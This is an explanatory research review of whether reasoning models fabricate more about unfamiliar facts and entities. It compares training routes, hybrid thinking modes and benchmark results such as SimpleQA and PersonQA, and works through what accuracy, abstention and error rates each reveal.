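# Does Longer Reasoning Make Language Models Fabricate More About Things They Do Not Know?

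## Reasoning models, unknown entities and how fabrication is counted

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from everything written so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numerical weights to fit a huge collection of documents. Its parametric knowledge is what it can later recall from those weights without a search engine or a document to consult. That knowledge has gaps, and when a question falls into one of these gaps, models often answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

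Researchers call such output hallucination, a loose term for many kinds of error. Fabrication is narrower and means giving specific details about something the model has no knowledge of. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or that the thing does not seem to exist.

Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built a growing number of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models are mainly intended for mathematics, programming and science, where longer reasoning clearly improves results. Its effect on a question about someone's birthday is less obvious. The extra text might help the model recall a fact it can only partly access, or lead it to admit that it doesn't know. It might also add invented details to a guess until the guess looks like knowledge.

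### How developers make a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace and then a final answer. The same weights generate both, one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far, so an early guess in the trace becomes part of the input for everything after it. No outside information enters the trace unless the model has a search tool. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one such model's traces, describes how phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark the points where a trace returns to an earlier step.

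Any language model will write out some reasoning if a user asks it to think step by step. A reasoning model has also gone through a training stage for reasoning at length. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of doing this training: supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and distillation alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek used all three within one family of models, which makes that family convenient for comparing them.

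DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose final answer a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For each problem, the procedure samples 16 responses and scores them, giving equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning inside prescribed tags, but without grading the reasoning itself. The procedure then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the weights to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. During training, the average response grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the reasoning traces.

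R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek therefore added supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, before the reinforcement learning. The examples were a few thousand R1-Zero traces with correct answers, which human annotators and another language model had rewritten into readable prose. Developers call this step a cold start. After the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again on data that included non-reasoning material, then ran a last round of reinforcement learning in which separate reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Yao and colleagues describe cold start plus reinforcement learning as the usual recipe for commercial flagship models.

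Distillation trains a model without trial and reward. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family to imitate 800,000 samples from R1. The smaller models learn to write like R1, but they have far fewer weights for storing facts.

In R1's mathematics training, a response earned an accuracy reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice science questions were scored the same way. This matters for fabrication because "I don't know" earned the same reward as a wrong answer. If one of 16 responses hits the right option by luck and the other 15 are a mix of wrong guesses and abstentions, the lucky guess gets a positive adjustment and the rest all get the same negative one. Kalai and colleagues make a general version of this argument about tests. When a correct answer earns one point and a blank earns nothing, guessing always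 has the higher expected score, and most of the benchmarks that developers compete on are scored this way.

That is only a reason to expect trouble. R1's checkable problems came from mathematics, code, science and logic, and experiments are needed to show whether a habit of always answering carries over to questions about obscure people and places. R1's training data also included 66,000 general prompts, some of them factual questions. Reward models scored the responses to these prompts, without an answer key.

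### Four situations behind a wrong answer

Studies often pool questions that put a model in quite different positions. In the simplest case, the question is about a real fact that the model knows. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define knowledge by the model's behaviour. They count a fact as encoded if the model answers correctly more than half the time in at least one task that recreates the passage where the fact originally appeared, such as a Wikipedia paragraph cut off just before the answer. They count it as known if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions about it, two asking in one direction and two in reverse. A model may complete the sentence that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Such a fact is encoded but not known, so thinking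 could recover it, and a wrong answer is a failure of recall.

Other facts are real but too rare for the model to have learned. Kalai and colleagues concentrate on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and so cannot be inferred from anything else the model has learned. Birthdays are the standard example, since only one of 365 possible dates is right. Their analysis implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When a model has not learned such a fact, its best reply is to abstain. Most tests record only the wrong date, so they cannot show whether the model never learned the right one or learned it and could not retrieve it.

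The entity may also not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta's researchers, gives the example of a user asking about Storyhouse, a made-up Hong Kong bookstore. Any specific description of it is fabrication. The term "unknown entity" covers this case as well as real people, events, terms and sources about which the model learned nothing usable. The two cases may be much alike for the model, which has no usable information about either, but they differ for the grader, because a real but obscure person has a birthday to check an answer against.

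Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factual error. They measure hallucination against what the model had access to, in its training data or in the prompt, and factuality against the world. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination.

Finally, a question may leave out a detail needed to answer it. "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" has no single answer unless the user specifies the season, however much the model knows about the series. The right response is to point out the gap, ask for the missing detail or answer conditionally. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, cites the company's published rules for model behaviour, under which it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask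 for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Because the flaw is in the question's wording and not in the model's knowledge, a model could be good at spotting it and still bad at recognising an invented name.

### Correct, wrong, abstained

SimpleQA, a widely used test of parametric knowledge, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single fixed answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if at least one of four answers sampled from OpenAI models was wrong. A grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

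Those three outcomes are enough to define every measure that matters here. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination ratio, as Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, use the term, is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, with abstentions not counted as wrong. The answer rate is the share of questions on which it does not abstain, and the error rate among answers is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. They are linked by an identity:

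$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all questions}} \times \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{answered}}$$

In words, the hallucination ratio equals the answer rate times the error rate among answers. Take two models and 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 40 | 80 |
| Correct | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Abstained | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 40% |
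| Hallucination ratio | 20% | 40% |
| Error rate among answers | 50% | 50% |

Model B has the higher accuracy, Model A has the lower hallucination ratio, and both have the same error rate among answers. Suppose that Model B is Model A after a change, such as more thinking. The hallucination ratio has doubled, though the model is no less reliable when it answers. Of its 40 additional answers, 20 are right, so Model A knew some of the answers it withheld. To answer 80 questions and keep the hallucination ratio at 20%, the model would have had to lower its error rate among answers to 25%.

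Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong one. Model A then scores 20 − 20*p* and Model B 40 − 40*p*, so Model B scores higher when *p* is below 1 and Model A when it is above 1. Under this score, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 90% at *p* = 9. SimpleQA's usual metric, the F-score, has no adjustable penalty. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct, which is about 29% for Model A and 44% for Model B.

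Papers use different names for these quantities, which causes confusion. The "hallucination rate, when not refused" in *HalluLens* is the error rate among answers, which equals 100% minus the "correct given attempted" of Wei and colleagues. The "error rate" in OpenAI's article is a share of all questions, so it is a hallucination ratio. The answer rate also depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". A study without that instruction may well find a different hallucination ratio for the same model.

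SimpleQA contains only questions about real facts, some of which a model knows and some of which it never learned. When a question is about an invented name, every substantive answer is wrong, so the error rate among answers is 100% by construction and the hallucination ratio equals the answer rate. Questions with missing information need a different scoring scheme, because the correct reply points out the gap, and a grader built for SimpleQA would probably mark that reply "not attempted".

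The grading is fairly reliable on average. Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the marks. But Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, graded the same responses ten times and looked at where the marks conflicted most. The recurring trouble spots included replies claiming that the information does not exist or is hard to find. One such reply reported that the major databases listed no Colombian footballer with the given name and birth year, and suggested that the name might be slightly different. A grader could take that as an abstention or as a false claim about a real person. Such replies are central to any study of unknown entities, though they are only a small part of a general knowledge test.

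Haas and colleagues also cleaned up the questions. The original set had wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their corrected version has 1,000 questions. They preferred questions that leading models had got wrong, so scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

### Three comparisons

The evidence on thinking and fabrication comes from three kinds of experiment. One kind compares a reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it was built from, or with the nearest released relative. This comparison measures the whole effect of the extra training, including any change in how often the model abstains, but it cannot isolate the effect of the thinking itself. The two models are also often imperfectly matched. DeepSeek-R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but Yao and colleagues found that model too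 expensive to run and used DeepSeek-V3, which had gone through conversational training of its own.

Other studies take a hybrid model, such as Qwen3-32B, and switch its thinking on or off. This adds or removes the reasoning trace while keeping the weights fixed. But the developer may have trained the two modes on different examples, in which case the switch changes more than the amount of text.

A third group of studies keeps thinking switched on and varies the thinking budget, the amount of reasoning text that a model may or must produce. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can help a model even where further thinking adds little, so a result about the switch does not show the effect of length. They lengthened thinking in three ways, depending on the model. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini accept a "reasoning effort" level, and Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a target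 number of tokens. For Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models, they appended the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking. Effort levels are built in by the developer, whereas appending "Wait" makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped, and the extra text may not resemble what the same model would have written at a higher setting.

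## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

The argument over whether reasoning models fabricate more began in 2025, when two developers seemed to report opposite results. Yao and colleagues recount that DeepSeek found R1 did better on SimpleQA after its reasoning training. In April, OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document describing their safety tests, that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on questions about people.

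The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. DeepSeek measured a gain over a model without reasoning training. OpenAI compared three reasoning models with each other, so its figures cannot show whether reasoning training increases fabrication, though they do help explain where o3's additional wrong answers came from.

### The PersonQA figures

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, with publicly available facts as the answers. For each model OpenAI gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate, but it does not specify whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted answers. On the first reading, whatever remains must be abstentions, which gives this breakdown:

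| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: abstained | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA: error rate among answers | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: abstained | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| SimpleQA: error rate among answers | 48% | 51% | 80% |

The correct and wrong rows are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them. On PersonQA, o1 declined more than a third of the questions and o3 declined 8%. Out of every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. These figures assume that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions. If it is a share of attempted answers, o1 answered 56% of the questions and o3 answered 88%, so the pattern is the same.

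OpenAI attributes the increase to o3 making more claims overall, which produces more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. That accounts for part of the increase. o3 answered 92% of the questions, and with o1's error rate among answers it would have got about 23% of all questions wrong. It got 33% wrong, so it was also less reliable when it answered. Some of that drop in reliability probably comes from answering more, since o1 presumably withheld the answers it was least sure of, and a model that withholds less attempts more of the hardest questions. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

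Whether o3 is the worse model here depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Under the penalised score of Wei and colleagues, o1 gets 47 − 16*p* and o3 gets 59 − 33*p*, where *p* is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one. o3 therefore scores higher when *p* is below about 0.7.

OpenAI calls the effect minor on SimpleQA, where o1 already answered 91% of the questions, leaving little room for an increase. o3 answered all of them, and its share of correct answers was two percentage points higher than o1's, while its share of wrong answers was seven points higher. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

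Outsiders can check little of this. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had released no further details of PersonQA. He found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines.

### Accuracy by training route

Yao and colleagues compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across model families. The models answered the SimpleQA questions and the 17,944 validation questions of TriviaQA, an easier trivia collection, without supporting documents. All models saw the same three worked examples, and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, graded the responses. Distilled models mostly lost accuracy and are treated separately. These are the accuracies for the other two training routes.

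| Training route | Pair | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
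| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

Every model that went through both stages improved on both tests. Except for DeepSeek's, the SimpleQA gains are one percentage point or less. If we treat two runs over 4,326 questions as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about half a point at these accuracies, so the larger GLM pair's gain of 0.6 points may be due to chance. The TriviaQA gains are too large to be due to chance. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, and the small MiMo model lost two-thirds of its correct answers on TriviaQA.

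Yao and colleagues conclude from these results that the full recipe generally reduces hallucination and that reinforcement learning alone increases it. Their grading instructions include a "not attempted" mark, but they report only the share of correct answers. That measure cannot support their conclusion because it counts an abstention and an invented answer the same. DeepSeek-V3 failed to answer correctly on 76.2% of SimpleQA and R1 on 71.5%, but those figures could contain almost any mix of abstentions and errors. If V3 had abstained on 30% of the questions and R1 on 5%, V3 would have been wrong on 46.2% and R1 on 66.5%, so the hallucination ratio would have risen sharply along with accuracy. Results on PersonQA show that both can rise together.

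The same gap in the reporting affects the models that did worse. Yao and colleagues found that some of them get stuck repeating a thought and never produce an answer. A model that does this more often than its counterpart would lose accuracy without fabricating anything.

Seven pairs also provide little evidence about whether the training route is the cause. The four reasoning models in the first group are finished commercial products, whereas Yao and colleagues describe models of the second kind as mostly intermediate steps, useful for generating training examples for the next model. A model whose reasoning training used only mathematics would also have missed the general prompts in R1's training, whatever the order of the stages.

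They tested one possible explanation, that heavy retraining overwrites facts, by computing the average absolute change in weights for each pair of models. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had changed almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet the GLM model gained on TriviaQA and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. Average change is a crude measure, since a small change in the right place can have a large effect. Still, such slight changes seem unlikely to have erased a third of what the Qwen model could recall. A change in how it goes about answering seems more likely.

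Their calibration test is closer to the question of abstention, because a poorly calibrated model is a poor judge of when to hold back an answer. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most frequent answer, and treated its share of the ten as the model's confidence. They then computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between that confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 with reasoning training for the larger GLM pair, but rose by 0.042, to 0.156, for DeepMath-Zero. However, these results come from only one model per route.

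They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations at the end of a question and predicts whether the answer will be right. They report that reinforcement learning alone destroys this information. But nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table exactly match TriviaQA accuracies printed elsewhere in the paper, including 68.1 and 70.8 for the larger GLM pair and 54.5 and 34.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero. This is probably a copying error, and the probe result should not count as evidence until someone corrects the table.

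### Resisting a plausible falsehood

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, came to the opposite conclusion about the same DeepSeek pair. They used three benchmarks that have little to do with recalling obscure facts. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that tend to draw out common human misconceptions, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA applies the same method to 450 questions in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge. The question-answering part of HaluEval has 10,000 items, each showing a question with two candidate answers and asking which one is factually correct. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on the first and last benchmarks and of correct choices on HaluEval:

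| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three. Li and Ng also report more hallucination in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, than in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. From these pairs and several distilled models, they conclude that reasoning training sharply raises hallucination. But in their results, o1 beats GPT-4o on every benchmark. GPT-4o and o1 are a looser match than V3 and R1, but it is strange that Li and Ng leave this result out of their argument.

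On HaluEval, the model chooses between two candidates, so random guessing would score 50%. R1 did barely better than that, and QwQ did far worse, at 29.6%. Not knowing the answers can't explain a score that far below chance. Either QwQ systematically preferred the false candidate, or it often failed to return a choice that the grader could use.

Li and Ng read R1's responses to 200 HaluEval items, drawn at random from those that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. They sorted the errors into four types. The most common was a mistake in an intermediate step that carried through to the answer. The second most common was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning. In a third type, R1 reached the right conclusion but kept reasoning until it abandoned it. The rest included incomplete outputs and answers that did not match the reference. Li and Ng suspect that the reward caused these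 errors, because it depends only on the final answer and does not penalize false intermediate steps.

The sample gives a fair idea of how longer reasoning can spoil an answer that was available. It can't show how the losses compare with the gains, because Li and Ng did not draw a matching sample of items that R1 got right and V3 got wrong. R1's net loss on HaluEval is about 1,900 items, but the gross losses and gains could both be much larger.

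This comparison also has little to do with unknown entities. HaluEval supplies both answers, so the model invents nothing and cannot abstain. TruthfulQA is more relevant because a judge of truthfulness should accept an abstention, which asserts nothing false, but a model can still fail by repeating a popular myth about something it knows well. The prompt that Li and Ng publish for instruction-tuned models asks for reasoning before the answer, so V3 probably wrote out some reasoning too, which further complicates the comparison.

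In their January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues compare these two studies. They see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but consider the question unsettled for models trained with the full recipe. The findings on the DeepSeek pair, at least, are compatible, since R1 may both recall somewhat more facts than V3 and be easier to persuade of a plausible falsehood.

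### Three outcomes on 39 questions

A team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did report abstentions separately, in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). Team members wrote more than a hundred short questions from their own niche interests, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. They kept 39 on which at least one model had failed, and ran each model four times. GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses with SimpleQA's instructions. The set turned out easier than SimpleQA. Three pairs in it are separately released reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the figures below are percentages, with the spread over the four runs:

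| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75.0 ± 5.3 | 22.4 ± 5.3 | 2.6 ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.7 ± 6.1 | 25.0 ± 4.9 | 1.3 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-instruct-2507 | 57.7 ± 3.3 | 39.7 ± 3.3 | 2.6 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-thinking-2507 | 63.5 ± 3.2 | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 2.6 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-instruct | 49.4 ± 2.5 | 46.8 ± 3.8 | 3.8 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-thinking | 52.6 ± 3.3 | 42.9 ± 4.4 | 4.5 ± 1.3 |

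The team remarks that R1 seems to hallucinate a bit more than V3. The difference is 2.6 points, or one question out of 39. The spread across runs is twice as large, and it covers only the randomness of the responses. A different set of 39 similar questions could easily move the accuracy by seven points. In the two Qwen pairs, the reasoning model gives fewer wrong answers, but these differences are no more reliable. The team warns against overclaiming from data on this scale.

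The table does show that all six models attempted at least 95% of the questions, with or without reasoning training, so there was little abstention for that training to reduce. Similarly, o3 never abstained, and got 86% right and 14% wrong.

### Longer answers

Short questions leave a model little room to elaborate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested long responses to six sets of prompts, including 183 requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They scored the responses with VeriScore, a tool that splits a text into checkable claims, searches Google for each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, or one minus the error rate. The number of supported claims measures how much correct detail a response contains.

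Precision fell from 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B to 38.3% for QwQ-32B, while the average number of supported claims rose from 21.9 to 27.3. This looks like a trade of precision for detail, as Chen and colleagues observe. But from V3 to R1, precision fell from 55.0% to 44.7% and supported claims also fell, from 30.7 to 27.0. Both reasoning models were less precise on all six sets.

The biographies come closest to testing fabrication about people. In them, QwQ made about as many supported claims as Qwen2.5-32B (10.7 against 10.1), but its precision was lower (15.5% against 26.5%), which implies that nearly all the claims it added were unsupported. GPT-4o also compared whole responses across the six sets for how well they followed the user's instruction, without checking facts. It still preferred QwQ's responses to Qwen2.5-32B's in 68% of cases, and R1's to V3's in 55%.

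Of the comparisons between separately released models, this one gives the clearest evidence that reasoning models assert more falsehoods, because it counts the claims themselves. However, all the checking was automatic, with no human validation. A true claim that the search results don't mention counts as unsupported, which would penalise a model that goes into more obscure detail. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, although this version of the paper dates from July 2026, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models.

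### What changes along with the thinking

To isolate the effect of thinking, someone would have to train two copies of one model on the same questions for the same length of time and let only one of them write a reasoning trace. None of these comparisons did this. Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to train models at full scale and relied on released ones, so they could not control for the pretraining text, the instruction-tuning data or the training schedule. When R1 beats V3 on SimpleQA, the cause could be its trace, its extra training on factual prompts or the conversational tuning that V3 alone received. The training reward can also affect precision, since Chen and colleagues raised the precision of a small model that writes long traces by rewarding it for supported claims.

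Reasoning models also answer in a different style, and the grading rules can count a difference in style as an error. SimpleQA's instructions, which Yao and colleagues reproduce, use the names of Barack Obama's daughters as an example. A reply that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted, while "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, as does a hedged wrong name. Two models with identical knowledge can therefore have different hallucination ratios because only one states its doubts. Reasoning models sometimes express doubt in the trace but not in the answer. The automatic analysis in *FlagEval Findings Report* flagged a mismatch between the certainty of the trace and that of the answer in 14% of R1-0528's responses to the 39 factual questions, and in 84% of those from the original Qwen3-235B.

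Differences in willingness to answer may matter most. A fair comparison would equalize the two models' answer rates before comparing their errors, for instance by keeping the same number of each model's most confident answers. On PersonQA, answer rates differed widely between two models from one developer, and the FlagEval table contains shifts nearly as large within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4, a hybrid model, abstained on 7.7% of the questions with thinking off and 14.7% with thinking on, while its wrong answers fell from 20.5% to 16.7%. When GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its abstentions fell from 32.7% to 9.0%, its wrong answers rose from 7.1% to 26.3%, and its correct answers rose by about four points. In a comparison of two separately trained models, either shift could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning training.

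## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Hybrid models allow a cleaner test because they use the same weights with thinking on or off. A difference in stored facts therefore can't explain a change in the hallucination ratio between the two modes.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how text alone switches thinking on and off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning trace between two markers and then gives its answer. With thinking off, the prompt includes both markers with nothing between them, so the model answers directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 skip the trace when the user sets the thinking budget to zero. GPT-5 instead has a "minimal" effort level, at which it wrote no reasoning tokens in the tests below.

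The two modes may still have been trained on different examples, and Wang and colleagues used slightly different sampling settings for each, as the developer recommends. In some studies, the prompt also changes with the mode.

### Six models on SimpleQA

Zhao and colleagues put 800 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions to six hybrid models with thinking on and off. They kept the thinking short, using low effort for the GPT-5 models, a budget of 256 tokens for Gemini and 1,024 for Claude, and no forced extension for the Qwen models. The reasoning traces averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens. The first two columns of figures are the percentages they reported, and the last two are calculated from them.

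| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 44.6 | 54.9 |
| | on | 41.4 | 14.9 | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 15.0 | 82.4 | 97.4 | 84.6 |
| | on | 22.1 | 40.6 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 41.7 | 69.8 |
| | on | 22.4 | 48.1 | 70.5 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
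| | on | 25.9 | 46.3 | 72.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 95.3 |
| | on | 3.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 4.0 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 92.4 |
| | on | 3.4 | 33.1 | 36.5 | 90.7 |

GPT-5 gained the most. With thinking on, it gave twice as many correct answers and about 40% fewer wrong ones. It attempted more questions, yet the share of its answers that were wrong halved. It would score higher than the minimal setting under any penalty for wrong answers.

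Qwen3-8B answered about 30 of the 800 questions correctly with thinking off and about 26 with thinking on, a difference well within chance. But thinking cut its answer rate from 81% to 33%, which removed about 375 wrong answers. The abstentions were not random, since dropping that many answers at random would have left only about 13 correct ones. Still, nine in ten of the answers it gave with thinking on were wrong. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern more weakly.

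Thinking, by contrast, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer rate by 29 points while its error rate among answers barely changed, so its hallucination ratio rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. Roughly a third of the additional answers were right. Under the penalised score of Wei and colleagues, thinking therefore helps this model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. Zhao and colleagues note that the non-thinking mode had a low ratio partly because it abstained on over 58% of the questions.

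The prompts complicate the other two cases. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 80% of the questions when told to answer only if sure, so Zhao and colleagues left that instruction out for these two models. Even so, GPT-5 mini began to abstain when it thought, and it also recalled more. Claude's prompts differed between the modes. The thinking prompt stated the token budget and told the model in capital letters to use all of it, while the non-thinking prompt did neither. Claude's gain in accuracy is small enough to be chance, but its answer rate rose by 12 points, which could be due to either the thinking or the instruction to use the whole budget. On the 39 questions in *FlagEval Findings Report*, the same model abstained more often with thinking on, but only by about three questions.

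The instruction to abstain also matters for Qwen3-8B. With thinking on, the model's hallucination ratio rose from 30% to over 90% when Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction. Thinking seems to help this model follow the instruction, so a user who asks a question without it would probably see little of the benefit.

Thinking lowered the error rate among answers for all six models on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The rate fell from 42% to 19% for GPT-5 and from 89% to 69% for Qwen3-8B. But thinking also raised GPT-5's answer rate from 25% to 80%, so its hallucination ratio, the share of all questions it answered wrongly, rose from 10.4% to 15.4%.

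### Answers that appear only with thinking

A typical SimpleQA question, such as who received a certain award in 2010, has no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why thinking should double GPT-5's accuracy. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in three hybrid models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from simple templates. They took only EntityQuestions question types with many possible answers, to make lucky guesses less likely.

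They wanted to know whether thinking makes a model more likely to give answers that it would sometimes give anyway, or whether it produces correct answers that the model otherwise almost never gives. A single attempt per question can't separate these, so they sampled each model 100 times per question and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the standard estimate is

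$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* samples drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With two correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. If thinking only made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach without thinking, the two modes' pass@k scores would converge as *k* grows, because enough attempts without thinking would find the same answers.

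Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened rather than closing as *k* increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets models reach some answers that are effectively unreachable without it. Weaker models gained more in relative terms. Questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning did not gain more than simple ones, but there were fewer than a hundred such questions and the confidence intervals are wide.

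Pass@k measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it doesn't distinguish invented answers from abstentions. A model that gives two correct answers and 98 invented ones has the same pass@k as a model that gives two correct answers and abstains 98 times. Someone who asks once and can't recognise the right answer is much worse off with the first model.

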